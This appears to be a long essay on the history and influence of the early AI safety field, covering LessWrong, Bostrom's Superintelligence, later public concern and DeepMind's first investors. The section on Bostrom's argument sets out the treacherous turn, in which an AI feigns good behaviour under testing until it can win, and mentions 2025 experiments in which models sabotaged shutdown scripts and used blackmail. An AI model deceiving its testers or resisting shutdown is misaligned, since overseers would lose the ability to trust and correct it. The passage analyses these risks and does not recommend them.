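Zack Davis, a member of the community since its 2008 meetups, explained this indirect approach in emails to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, in August 2025. Metz was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community of people alert to the dangers of AGI, and had succeeded. Davis compared Yudkowsky with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books also forecast superintelligence but did not have the same effect. He said Kurzweil's readers heard promises of immortality and associated them with religion, whereas Yudkowsky wrote in a way that people fluent in science and technology found credible. Davis suspects that Yudkowsky had to "back up" and teach people how to weigh strange claims before they would consider his claims about AI.

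One of the essays is about a journalist who has to explain each day why bond prices went up or down. The journalist can invent a good explanation for either result afterwards, but to prepare explanations in advance, he has to decide how much effort to put into each. The more likely a rise seems, the less effort a fall deserves. Dividing the effort amounts to assigning probabilities, even if the journalist insists that nobody can know the future. Other essays extend this to events that have never happened. A reader who accepted this couldn't dismiss an AI catastrophe as science fiction and had to say how likely it was. Even a fairly low probability made it seem odd that almost nobody was working on the problem.

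Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, argues less flatteringly that people get attention for alarming predictions faster than they get credit for correct ones. In his view, Kurzweil's forecasts have proved remarkably accurate, yet Yudkowsky became better known without a similar record. That may explain Yudkowsky's later fame, but it fits LessWrong's early readers poorly, since most of them had evidently come for something other than his warnings about AI. In the site's 2013 user survey, only 14% picked unfriendly AI from a list of global catastrophic risks, behind engineered pandemics at 23% and environmental collapse at 15%.

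### What the writing cost

The essays and the novel took Yudkowsky about seven and a half years to write in total. At his 2011 salary of about $80,000 a year, a rough upper limit on the cost of writing them is $600,000, excluding the cost of running the website. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because he also did research in those years.

Readers contributed far more time than the institute did. The 1,457 people who answered the question in 2013 spent an average of 13 minutes a day on LessWrong, which adds up to nearly sixty full-time jobs. Most of this was leisure time that would otherwise have been spent on other websites. But people other than Yudkowsky wrote for LessWrong without pay, and their work was a real input that appears in no budget.

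Some readers also gave money. In the same survey, 1,191 people reported how much they gave each year to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that runs workshops on reasoning. The average was $307, for a total of about $366,000, equal to roughly a fifth of MIRI's income that year. At least three quarters of these people gave nothing, so the total depends on a few large donors, some of whom might have given anyway. Still, donations alone may have covered the cost of the writing within a few years.

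Later recruitment cost much more. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The foundation's team that funds recruiting and training people, mostly for AI safety, gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

### Four people who came through LessWrong

In December 2010, Paul Christiano, then a mathematics student at MIT, posted a proposal on LessWrong for using encryption to confine an untrustworthy AI. He later co-wrote the FairBot paper, took a doctorate at Berkeley and worked on alignment at OpenAI. He was discussing AI safety on the site well before any large company would have hired him to work on it, but his posts don't show whether he would have taken up the subject without LessWrong.

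Nate Soares changed careers more abruptly. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he worked at Microsoft and Google before spending more than a decade on AI alignment. In 2013 he was posting reviews on LessWrong of textbooks from MIRI's reading list for would-be researchers. MIRI hired him in 2014 and made him its executive director in 2015. Soares might have worried about AI without LessWrong, but he could hardly have found the reading list, the audience and the job anywhere else.

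Ryan Kidd is a harder case. He helps run MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes his story among several that Asya Bergal collected from people whose work she admires. Kidd read LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel in high school, but did not expect AGI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. By then he was doing a physics doctorate in Queensland, and his interests had moved from climate change to nuclear winter. He took an online course, failed to get two jobs and joined the MATS pilot. He sent its organisers a document on how to improve it, and they invited him to join them. The early reading may have prepared him for this path, or it may just be what a teenager with his interests would have read.

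The institute failed to keep some of the people it found through LessWrong. Vladimir Slepnev, who first wrote up the proof that two FairBots cooperate, was a regular on the site and became a research associate of the institute while working at Google. He had hoped to do mathematics but found less of the kind he liked than he had expected, and he could not keep up with several emails a day about saving the world. He soon left the programme.

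### What people say influenced them

The 2013 survey is the best evidence on how people found LessWrong. It was open to anyone who used the site for 40 days, and 1,636 people answered. Of these, 400 (24%) had come through the Harry Potter novel, 23% had followed a link from another blog, 17% had been there since Overcoming Bias, and 15% had come through a friend. More than half had read all of the novel published by then, but only about a quarter had read all the Sequences.

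But few of these people were researchers. Only 47 worked in AI of any kind, and 661 were students, some of whom would presumably choose a career in the next few years. The survey is therefore good evidence that a novel can bring people to a website, but only weak evidence that it can bring them to a profession. The results also depended on who chose to answer. *2023 Survey Results* (2024) shows that the number of responses rose from 166 in 2009 to 3,083 in 2016, then fell to 61 in 2020. The readership can't have changed that much, so the numbers must partly reflect how well the organisers advertised.

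In 2020 Open Philanthropy invited a more relevant group to take a survey: 242 people whom its staff and advisers thought likely to do especially valuable work on humanity's long-term future. The 217 who answered worked on engineered pandemics and other risks as well as AI. Most of them spent around three hours on the questions, for which Open Philanthropy offered $200. They first listed, without prompting, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Then they rated how much each of 34 named organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them. An influence earned 1 point if it had helped someone slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost points on the same scale for harm.

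Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists Yudkowsky's works among the seven influences that did best across several ways of counting. The other six were Bostrom's works, the philosopher Peter Singer's works, FHI, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. LessWrong, which the survey counted separately from Yudkowsky's essays, was in a second tier with CFAR and OpenAI. No influence received more than 10% of the points.

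This survey probably understates the influence of the early work. It focused on people who had come to Open Philanthropy's attention since mid-2017, and half of the respondents had first encountered the relevant ideas in 2015 or later. People like Christiano and Soares, whom LessWrong reached when it had few rivals, were mostly outside the sample.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 of 329 people, including staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations. When asked for their four main influences, 82 (25%) named a university group and 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours. Yudkowsky's writing came fourth, just behind effective altruism conferences, with 37 people (11%). Twelve people named Bostrom's writing, and another 12 named LessWrong. By then Yudkowsky's essays were about fifteen years old and cost nothing further to produce, while the conferences needed new funding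 every year.

Dividing the $600,000 upper limit by those 37 people gives about $16,000 each. If the writing deserves a quarter of the credit, because each person could name four influences, the figure is about $65,000. Both figures are well below the yearly cost of one researcher at a company, and the survey missed many people whom the essays influenced. But these are averages, and a donor in 2009 could not have paid another $600,000 for a second set of equally influential essays. They are also what MacAskill calls a return on investment.

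### Why these numbers are hard to trust

People are not very good at identifying what influenced them. In a sample of 50 answers from 2020, about a fifth of the respondents named one organisation or piece of writing among their four main influences, but ranked something else above it when they saw the list of 34. People who are asked whether an organisation helped them may also report whether they like it.

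The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Both Open Philanthropy surveys went to people a funder already considered promising, and the funder was partly checking whether its own grants had worked. Open surveys can be skewed by who hears about them. A critic of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* pointed out that LessWrong had advertised it on its main page, while Giving What We Can, a group for people who pledge part of their income to charity, had not emailed its members, so LessWrong's readers would be over-represented.

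Rose stresses that the 2020 answers are mostly success stories. Someone who read a few of Yudkowsky's essays, disliked the tone and went into another field would not have received an invitation. There is some reason to think such people exist, because respondents more often reported bad feelings about organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community and said these had held them back. A full account would subtract the researchers whom LessWrong put off, but nobody knows how many there were.

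Some people would also have come to AI safety by another route. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher who began a master's degree in deep learning in Montreal in 2013 recalls having worried that competition would drive people to replace themselves with AI. The researcher knew of similar arguments from obscure corners of the internet and thought them pretty good, but was never quite convinced that a superintelligence would necessarily want to take over. For people like this, LessWrong was at most a supplement to their own reasons for concern.

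Wei Dai's experience suggests the opposite. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, read Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1994, his first year at college, and began to worry that AI would one day take over. But he assumed that plenty of smarter people would be working on the problem, so he went into applied cryptography instead. In fact almost nobody was working on it, and nobody would work on it full time for another six years.

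Dai already had the worry and the ability, and lacked only the knowledge that people were needed. Others were in the same position much later. One of the people in Bergal's collection decided in high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but had no idea that anyone was working on it. LessWrong may have been most valuable for telling people like these how few others were working on the problem, which is much easier than changing their minds. They could also learn this elsewhere. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai was writing on the Extropians mailing list, for enthusiasts of future technology, by 1997 and on SL4, a list about superintelligence, by 2002. He moved to LessWrong in 2009, so the site gained a contributor who was already active on older forums.

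### Whether one community was too narrow

Recruiting through one man's writing tends to produce people who resemble one another. The 2013 respondents were 89% male and 84% white and non-Hispanic, with an average age of 27, and 64% leaned towards judging actions by their consequences. People who have all learned to think from the same essays may share the same mistakes. One person in the field counted about a dozen people who attended the same university college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full time in AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. This suggests that people were picking up the idea from their friends. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is real than if each had reached that conclusion independently.

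Richard Ngo, who defends agent foundations, thinks the early recruits were better than those who came later. He says people who need a softened message or the approval of respectable colleagues are seldom the clearest thinkers, although he admits that he once needed a lot of such approval himself. If he is right, long and eccentric essays would be a useful filter. Someone who hosted about 60 people at retreats in 2022 and 2023, after recruitment had become more organised, judged that only two of them clearly understood the main ideas of alignment. But the people making these judgements learned the subject from the early writers, and would naturally be impressed by others who think the same way.

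A better reply is that the community produced dissenters. Christiano came to expect fairly gradual and predictable progress in AI, while Yudkowsky expected sudden leaps. Ngo credits Christiano and a few others with creating an approach based on studying safety in machine learning systems, the main alternative to MIRI's. LessWrong more clearly narrowed the field's membership than its ideas.

It is also unclear whether a broader group was available. Dai has asked why "a bunch of kids/students" founded the field, rather than anyone with an established reputation. Ngo answered that young outsiders usually start new fields, because older people have more to lose. Dai replied that established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory and several other subjects. Vinge, a professor of computer science who in 1993 published an influential essay on the coming of superhuman intelligence, would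 have been an obvious candidate, but as far as Dai knows he never had any contact with the people who took up the problem.

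## Bostrom's Superintelligence and later public concern

The early field had one leader at a famous university, Nick Bostrom, who ran FHI at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in July 2014, reached people who would never have read LessWrong. Few of its ideas were new. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) credits Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic thought.

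### FHI's money and methods

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for a few people to work at FHI for three years. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) repeats an institute legend that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

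Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, wrote its history. The main sums in Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, are these:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| The same school, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| A private donor to that programme | 2012–2014 | £0.225m |
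| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

Bostrom used the money to free a few unusual people from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and they held few meetings except to discuss ideas. Their contracts lasted only two or three years, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them.

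At first FHI had little protection from the pressure to win grants. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and one of its first big projects was an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. A member complained on LessWrong that the shortage of unrestricted money forced FHI to chase academic grants and do less relevant work, which potential donors might then hold against it. An extra unrestricted pound would therefore have bought more work on AI almost at once. A decade later it might have bought nothing, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity for hiring and froze it altogether in 2020, leaving a large part of the £13.3 million unspent.

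*Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing in 2009 about threats to human survival. The chapter kept growing until he made it a book of its own. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, over the next two years. A study group discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own.

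The book's cost can only be guessed at. Five years of a senior academic's time, at an assumed £100,000 a year with overheads, would cost £500,000, or about $800,000 at the time. This estimate ignores the other work Bostrom did in those years, but it also leaves out the time his colleagues gave to the draft. A very loose upper limit is the funding FHI received from Martin's school and private donors before 2016, which was at most £3.5 million and paid for much else. Some of it supported Overcoming Bias, which started as an FHI group blog and led to LessWrong.

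MacAskill attended seminars on the draft of *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had found them frustrating because the subject seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and unlikely to have much impact. He now thinks he was wrong, and that the book has enormously influenced how people discuss AI, though most of them don't know where the ideas came from.

MacAskill's testimony is better evidence than most testimony about the period because he had expected the opposite. But he offered it as a reason for his current work, similar groundwork on other problems that advanced AI might bring. He was also talking about influence on a conversation, much of which takes place among people he knows.

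### The argument of the book

Bostrom worries that an AI could learn to improve itself and soon far surpass human intelligence. He argues that human survival could then depend on the AI, much as the survival of gorillas now depends on humans. He considers this dangerous because, according to his orthogonality thesis, great intelligence need not come with good intentions.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Suppose a program considers many possible plans, predicts what each would lead to, and picks the one with the highest score. Its makers could score plans by the number of lives saved or the number of paperclips produced, and the same search would work for both. Improving the search would make the program better at either job, but nothing in the search determines what the score should be. Bostrom concludes that almost any level of intelligence could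 in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Some philosophers reply that a truly rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom can grant this, because a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. A more practical objection is that the thesis shows only that a bad goal is possible, not that it is likely. Bostrom added that simple, pointless goals are easier to program than human values, so a developer in a hurry might well install one. This argument is weaker now that developers train models on vast amounts of human writing instead of writing out their goals by hand. Such models understand a good deal about what people value. But as Bengio points out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a machine can understand what people want without doing it.

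An AI with almost any goal would also have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, as Omohundro had argued. One might hope to catch a dangerous AI by testing it first. Bostrom's argument against relying on this is known as the treacherous turn:

1. Suppose an AI has a goal its makers would reject, and knows that they will change it or shut it down if they find out.
2. While the AI is weak, it would lose an open conflict. Its best way to reach its goal is to behave well and wait.
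3. An AI with good goals behaves well too, so the makers see the same thing in both cases.
4. Once the AI is strong enough to expect to win, good behaviour no longer helps it, and it stops.

Bostrom imagines years in which self-driving cars and military drones have fewer accidents as their software gets smarter. People would naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer. But all their evidence would come from systems too weak to gain anything by turning on people.

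The argument can be put in terms of probability. A clean test should change the odds that an AI is safe as follows:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a safe AI passes ÷ chance that an unsafe AI passes)

If safe and unsafe AIs both always pass, even a thousand clean tests provide no evidence that an AI is safe. But if a safe AI always passes and an unsafe one has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving itself away on each test, ten clean tests nearly triple the odds that the AI is safe, and fifty multiply them by almost 200. The value of clean tests therefore depends heavily on how well an AI can deceive people when it first has a reason to try. Critics expect the early attempts to be clumsy, and the language models that sabotaged shutdown scripts and resorted to blackmail in experiments in 2025 did so in ways that researchers could easily see. This is somewhat reassuring,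 although researchers can only count the attempts they notice.

Bostrom also suspected that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one. Progress might look slow for decades while machines reached the level of a mouse, a chimpanzee and then a dull person. The step from there to genius could be short, because the brains of a dull person and a genius are almost identical.

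Bostrom was less certain than people often assume. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in a note that he didn't know which ones.

### Praise and ridicule, 2014 and 2015

*Superintelligence* ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That is remarkable for dense academic philosophy, but the list covers only science books, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public was reading.

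Superintelligence had its influence mainly through its famous readers. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it, and said during a talk in China that he could not understand how people failed to see the size of the challenge. Sam Altman, who had recently taken over the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, published two blog posts on the danger of superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015. In the first he called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and in the second he argued for government regulation. He helped found OpenAI later that year.

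These warnings also had sources other than the book. Stephen Hawking had published one in May 2014, two months before the book came out, in an article written with Max Tegmark, computer scientist Stuart Russell and physicist Frank Wilczek. The article was partly a response to the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, and partly a product of the early AI safety field, since Tegmark was then setting up the Future of Life Institute.

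Researchers who built AI were mostly unimpressed. Khatchadourian collected their replies. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thought the debate was really about religion, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said that AI was "eons away".

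Most of these replies were about timing and did not address Bostrom's reasoning. Etzioni admitted that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions, but said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like true AI within five to ten years. ChatGPT came out seven years after he said this. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT thought that a machine that could describe a picture was at least twenty years away, but Google announced one the following month. Poggio answered that the program was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

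Two meetings give some idea of how opinion moved. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss long-term dangers, and most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. When Tegmark held a similar meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work on safety. Between the two meetings, Bostrom's book had appeared and deep learning had had its first great successes. Russell said that almost everyone he talked to had seen progress they hadn't expected, and this might have made them more willing to listen even without the book.

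The book clearly helped FHI. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from a grant round that Musk funded, and the European Research Council awarded them €2 million for work on decisions under deep uncertainty. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Google, met Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London, while Khatchadourian stood nearby. Hinton said he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Asked whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

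Hinton had therefore heard the worry from Bostrom's circle eight years before he became famous for it, and he already accepted much of it, but it did not change what he did. He left Google in May 2023, at 75, partly because of his age and partly to speak about the dangers of AI. He told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to human survival until PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. According to Popular Science, he had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

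Hinton had also changed his mind about how machines compare with brains. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his point that many copies of one model can run at once and pass on whatever one copy learns to all the others, while people have to teach each other slowly. Bostrom had already listed this in *Superintelligence* among the advantages of digital minds. Hinton also said that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon discover that getting more control helps with almost anything else. This is Omohundro's argument, which Bostrom had made well known. Hinton may have picked up both points from Bostrom or others, or worked them out himself, since each takes only a sentence to state.

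Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has described his change of mind in more detail. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his career. Human-level AI still seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He thought it was good that somebody studied safety, and carried on with his work as before.

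When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He cut his estimate of the time left from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He read more about AI safety only after this, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

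In both accounts, the decisive moment came in 2022 or 2023 and is attributed to machines. The early field still played a part in Bengio's case, because its arguments and research were available when he looked for them. Russell is a possible link to Bostrom, who counted him among his most vocal supporters in AI, and Russell gave the main address at a conference that FHI hosted in 2013. But in the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, Russell had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded. Bengio might have received much the same book from him even if FHI had never existed.

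The early arguments may have influenced what Hinton and Bengio feared about AI more than whether they feared it. Hinton had long objected to autonomous weapons, and Bengio had called for a ban on them and worked on discrimination. If there had been no literature on losing control of AI, ChatGPT might have made them worry more about those problems. In 2023 Bengio was concerned about deliberate misuse, but he also gave a great deal of attention to machines that escape control.

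### Polls, films and chatbots

Public concern about AI rose at about the same time. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. It then rose to 52% in August 2023 and was 50% in 2025. The question covers jobs and privacy as well as catastrophe, so a concerned answer doesn't show that someone fears extinction.

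In Monmouth University polls, 44% of Americans in 2015 and 55% in January 2023 were worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The 2015 figure is surprisingly high, since few of these people can have read Bostrom. Some had perhaps seen headlines about Musk and Hawking, and many more must have seen *The Terminator*.

Films therefore arguably deserve part of the credit. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills astronauts because their plan to disconnect it would endanger its mission, which is quite close to the argument about instrumental goals. When Bengio explains how machines can misread instructions, he mentions both Russell's book and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a military computer that takes over the world.

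Films had shown dangerous machines for decades before 2023, so they cannot explain why concern rose when it did. They may even have delayed serious work. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics avoided the subject because they didn't want to be mistaken for cranks and science-fiction writers. Superintelligence, a long, dry book by an Oxford professor, could make the subject more respectable in a way that another film could not. It also explained things the films mostly left out, such as why a machine without malice might be dangerous and why good behaviour in tests might prove little.

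Chatbots explain the timing of public concern much better than *Superintelligence* does. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference whose main panel included Bostrom, Russell, Soares and Musk, and wrote an article for *Vox* complaining that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. In 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists and insurers would be preparing for it, and he now thinks such institutions are poor at prediction. He was also impressed by what people he had met at the conference went on to do. Chris Olah helped to found Anthropic and the study of what happens inside neural networks, Amanda Askell shaped the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews is no longer an outsider,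 since he now works for the foundation that used to be Open Philanthropy.

One reader accepted that the AI safety movement had been right about how fast the technology would advance, but doubted that it had changed much. The reader suggested that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without it, once language models were as good as today's. Others answered that the movement had trained people and helped to staff government institutes and independent testing groups, often by persuading people to accept lower pay. The sceptic was still right to separate accuracy from influence, since a correct forecast may be a reason to listen to the same forecasters again but is not evidence that the forecast had any effect.

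Matthews, MacAskill, Hinton and Bengio all encountered the arguments years before 2022 but were not much moved by them at the time. Musk and Altman were moved almost immediately. On this evidence, the book at first influenced mainly a few people with the money or position to act on it, and had little effect on general opinion until machines could hold a conversation.

### Who organised the warnings

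Once people were alarmed, organisations that grew out of the early field were ready to gather signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed it, including Bengio.

A much shorter statement followed on 30 May, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Obsolete names Hinton and Bengio as its lead signatories, followed by Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised it. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, credits 80,000 Hours with turning him towards AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had given the centre about $5 million the year before. The idea of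 a single sentence came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who had studied in Montreal and whom Bengio thanks in his essay.

The sentence groups AI with the same dangers that Bostrom had brought together in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-edited in 2008. Hinton and Bengio would surely have spoken out anyway, and newspapers would have quoted them. But the heads of rival companies seem less likely to have agreed on a text about extinction within six months of ChatGPT if nobody had already built the organisations, found the donors and made it respectable to talk about extinction. The early field may have gained a year or two this way. This is a guess, but that would be a long time at the current pace of AI.

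Some of the later warnings came directly from the early field. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) made MIRI's case to a general audience and became a *New York Times* bestseller that September. Its success shows that the old argument could find a large audience once readers had used a chatbot, though not how many of them the book persuaded.

Public attention surged again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. People listened to Coxon and Hubinger largely because they worked close to the most capable AI systems. But Hubinger had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic.

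## How DeepMind met its first investors

Early AI safety work also influenced who would build powerful AI. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London with the aim of building AGI. They met their first large investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute, which held a conference and, at no cost, introduced them to him.

### From a lecture to Thiel's party

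Legg was a computer scientist who had helped to popularise the term AGI. *Book Review*, millicosm's essay on a recent history of DeepMind, describes him as Hassabis's link to a scene that included Ray Kurzweil, the theorist Marcus Hutter and Yudkowsky.

*The Infinity Machine* (2026), by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with critics and rivals. It traces DeepMind's founding to a 2009 lecture in which Legg forecast superintelligence by about 2030. Mallaby described a recording of the lecture to the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. In the recording, Legg smiles as he says that such machines might be impossible to control, and when someone in the audience asks how to stop them, he repeats the question and giggles. Two years later, when DeepMind was already operating, he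 named AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century. Legg had adopted the Singularity Institute's worry about AI but not its conclusion that safety had to come first.

Hassabis already believed that AGI was possible. He had been one of the best junior chess players in the world, then a computer game designer, then a neuroscientist, and he had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17. He needed money. In August 2010, he and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who by then had been donating to the institute for more than four years.

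According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's home planning to talk to him about chess. He told Thiel, a strong player, that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. DeepMind's first accounts begin on 23 September, less than six weeks after the Summit, and the first investment followed in early 2011.

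### Yudkowsky's part and Nosek's

The two main accounts differ over who deserves the credit. Hagey gives Yudkowsky a large role, both in the article *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* and in the book behind it, *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman. In this version, Yudkowsky shaped Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders (evidently Legg), and then brought the company and Thiel together.

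Mallaby accepts that Yudkowsky's endorsement mattered to Thiel, but says Luke Nosek drove the investment. Nosek had worked with Thiel at PayPal and was a partner in Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. The firm had done very well out of SpaceX, which Nosek had championed, and he was looking for another founder like Elon Musk. Mallaby told Ferriss that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and that the other partners thought London was an absurd place for a technology company. Nosek offered to fly there for the board meetings.

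Thiel shared the doubts about London. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought the power of Silicon Valley was "sort of mythical". The founders had to talk him out of making them move.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Hagey explains why a rich investor was ready to listen to two strangers who wanted to build a thinking machine, and Mallaby explains how the conversation led to an investment. Each account also reflects the book it comes from. Hagey was tracing how ideas spread from Yudkowsky to Thiel and then to Altman, while Mallaby spent much of his time with Hassabis, who would naturally remember winning people over by his own efforts.

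Even without Yudkowsky's introduction, the two founders would have had a good chance of meeting Thiel that weekend, because they were speaking at a conference he supported. The partners would probably have rejected the deal without Nosek. If there had been no Summit, it is hard to see how a neuroscientist and a theorist from London would have reached Thiel at all, at least that year. So the conference probably mattered more than Yudkowsky's personal word, and Hagey's headline overstates the importance of one relationship. But the Singularity Institute also ran the conference, so this shifts credit within the early field more than it reduces it.

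### The rounds and the shares

Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund put in $2 million at a valuation of $4 million and got half of DeepMind. Half is right if the $4 million included the new money, but if it didn't, the fund got a third. *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blog post that reconstructs the list of shareholders, puts the first round at £2 million in February 2011, or about $3.2 million at the time. Smaller investors may account for the difference, or one of the two sources may have the wrong currency.

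According to the same reconstruction, DeepMind then raised £15 million between December 2011 and February 2012, and £25 million in 2013. The first round was therefore less than 5% of the £42 million investors put in before the sale to Google.

Jaan Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, and he has corrected the common claim that he was, alongside Thiel, one of its original backers. His investment fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

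Pulse took the other shareholdings from the British company register. The table shows what each stake was worth at $600 million, one of several reported sale prices, and does not account for any share options.

| Shareholder in January 2014 | Share of DeepMind | Value at $600m |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | $164m |
| Demis Hassabis | 20.9% | $126m |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 5.3% | $32m |
| Shane Legg | 4.5% | $27m |
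| Elon Musk's trust | 3.1% | $18m |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | about 1% | about $6m |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.1% | $0.5m |

Founders Fund held a larger stake in DeepMind than any one founder, though a smaller one than the three founders combined. Its stake was worth about a hundred times the total that Thiel's foundation gave to the Singularity Institute. Even Tallinn's 1% was worth more than three times his lifetime donations to MIRI. Investing in DeepMind was a better way to grow money for later use than anything else the early donors are known to have done with an AI company before 2015.

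Their investment gave them less control than one might expect from these figures. Nosek sat on the board, but DeepMind told Pulse that the founders always held a majority of its seats. An investor who owned 1% and worried about safety could do little more than ask questions and hope for honest answers.

### The sale to Google and its conditions

Founders Fund became less enthusiastic about DeepMind over time. According to a LessWrong post called *Book review*, which also discusses Mallaby's history, Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else did, but by late 2012 he thought AI was too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek kept promising Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the next round. In the third round, the firm decided at the last minute not to lead, but still invested some money. Other partners had been asking what the product would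 be, which infuriated Hassabis, who thought AGI would change every product.

By then Hassabis was spending about half his time raising money in California and hated it. Musk helped bring Google in by boasting about his DeepMind shares to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk also tried to buy the company himself. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seemed just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI. Google could credibly promise enough computing power, and in January 2014 it bought DeepMind for about £400 million.

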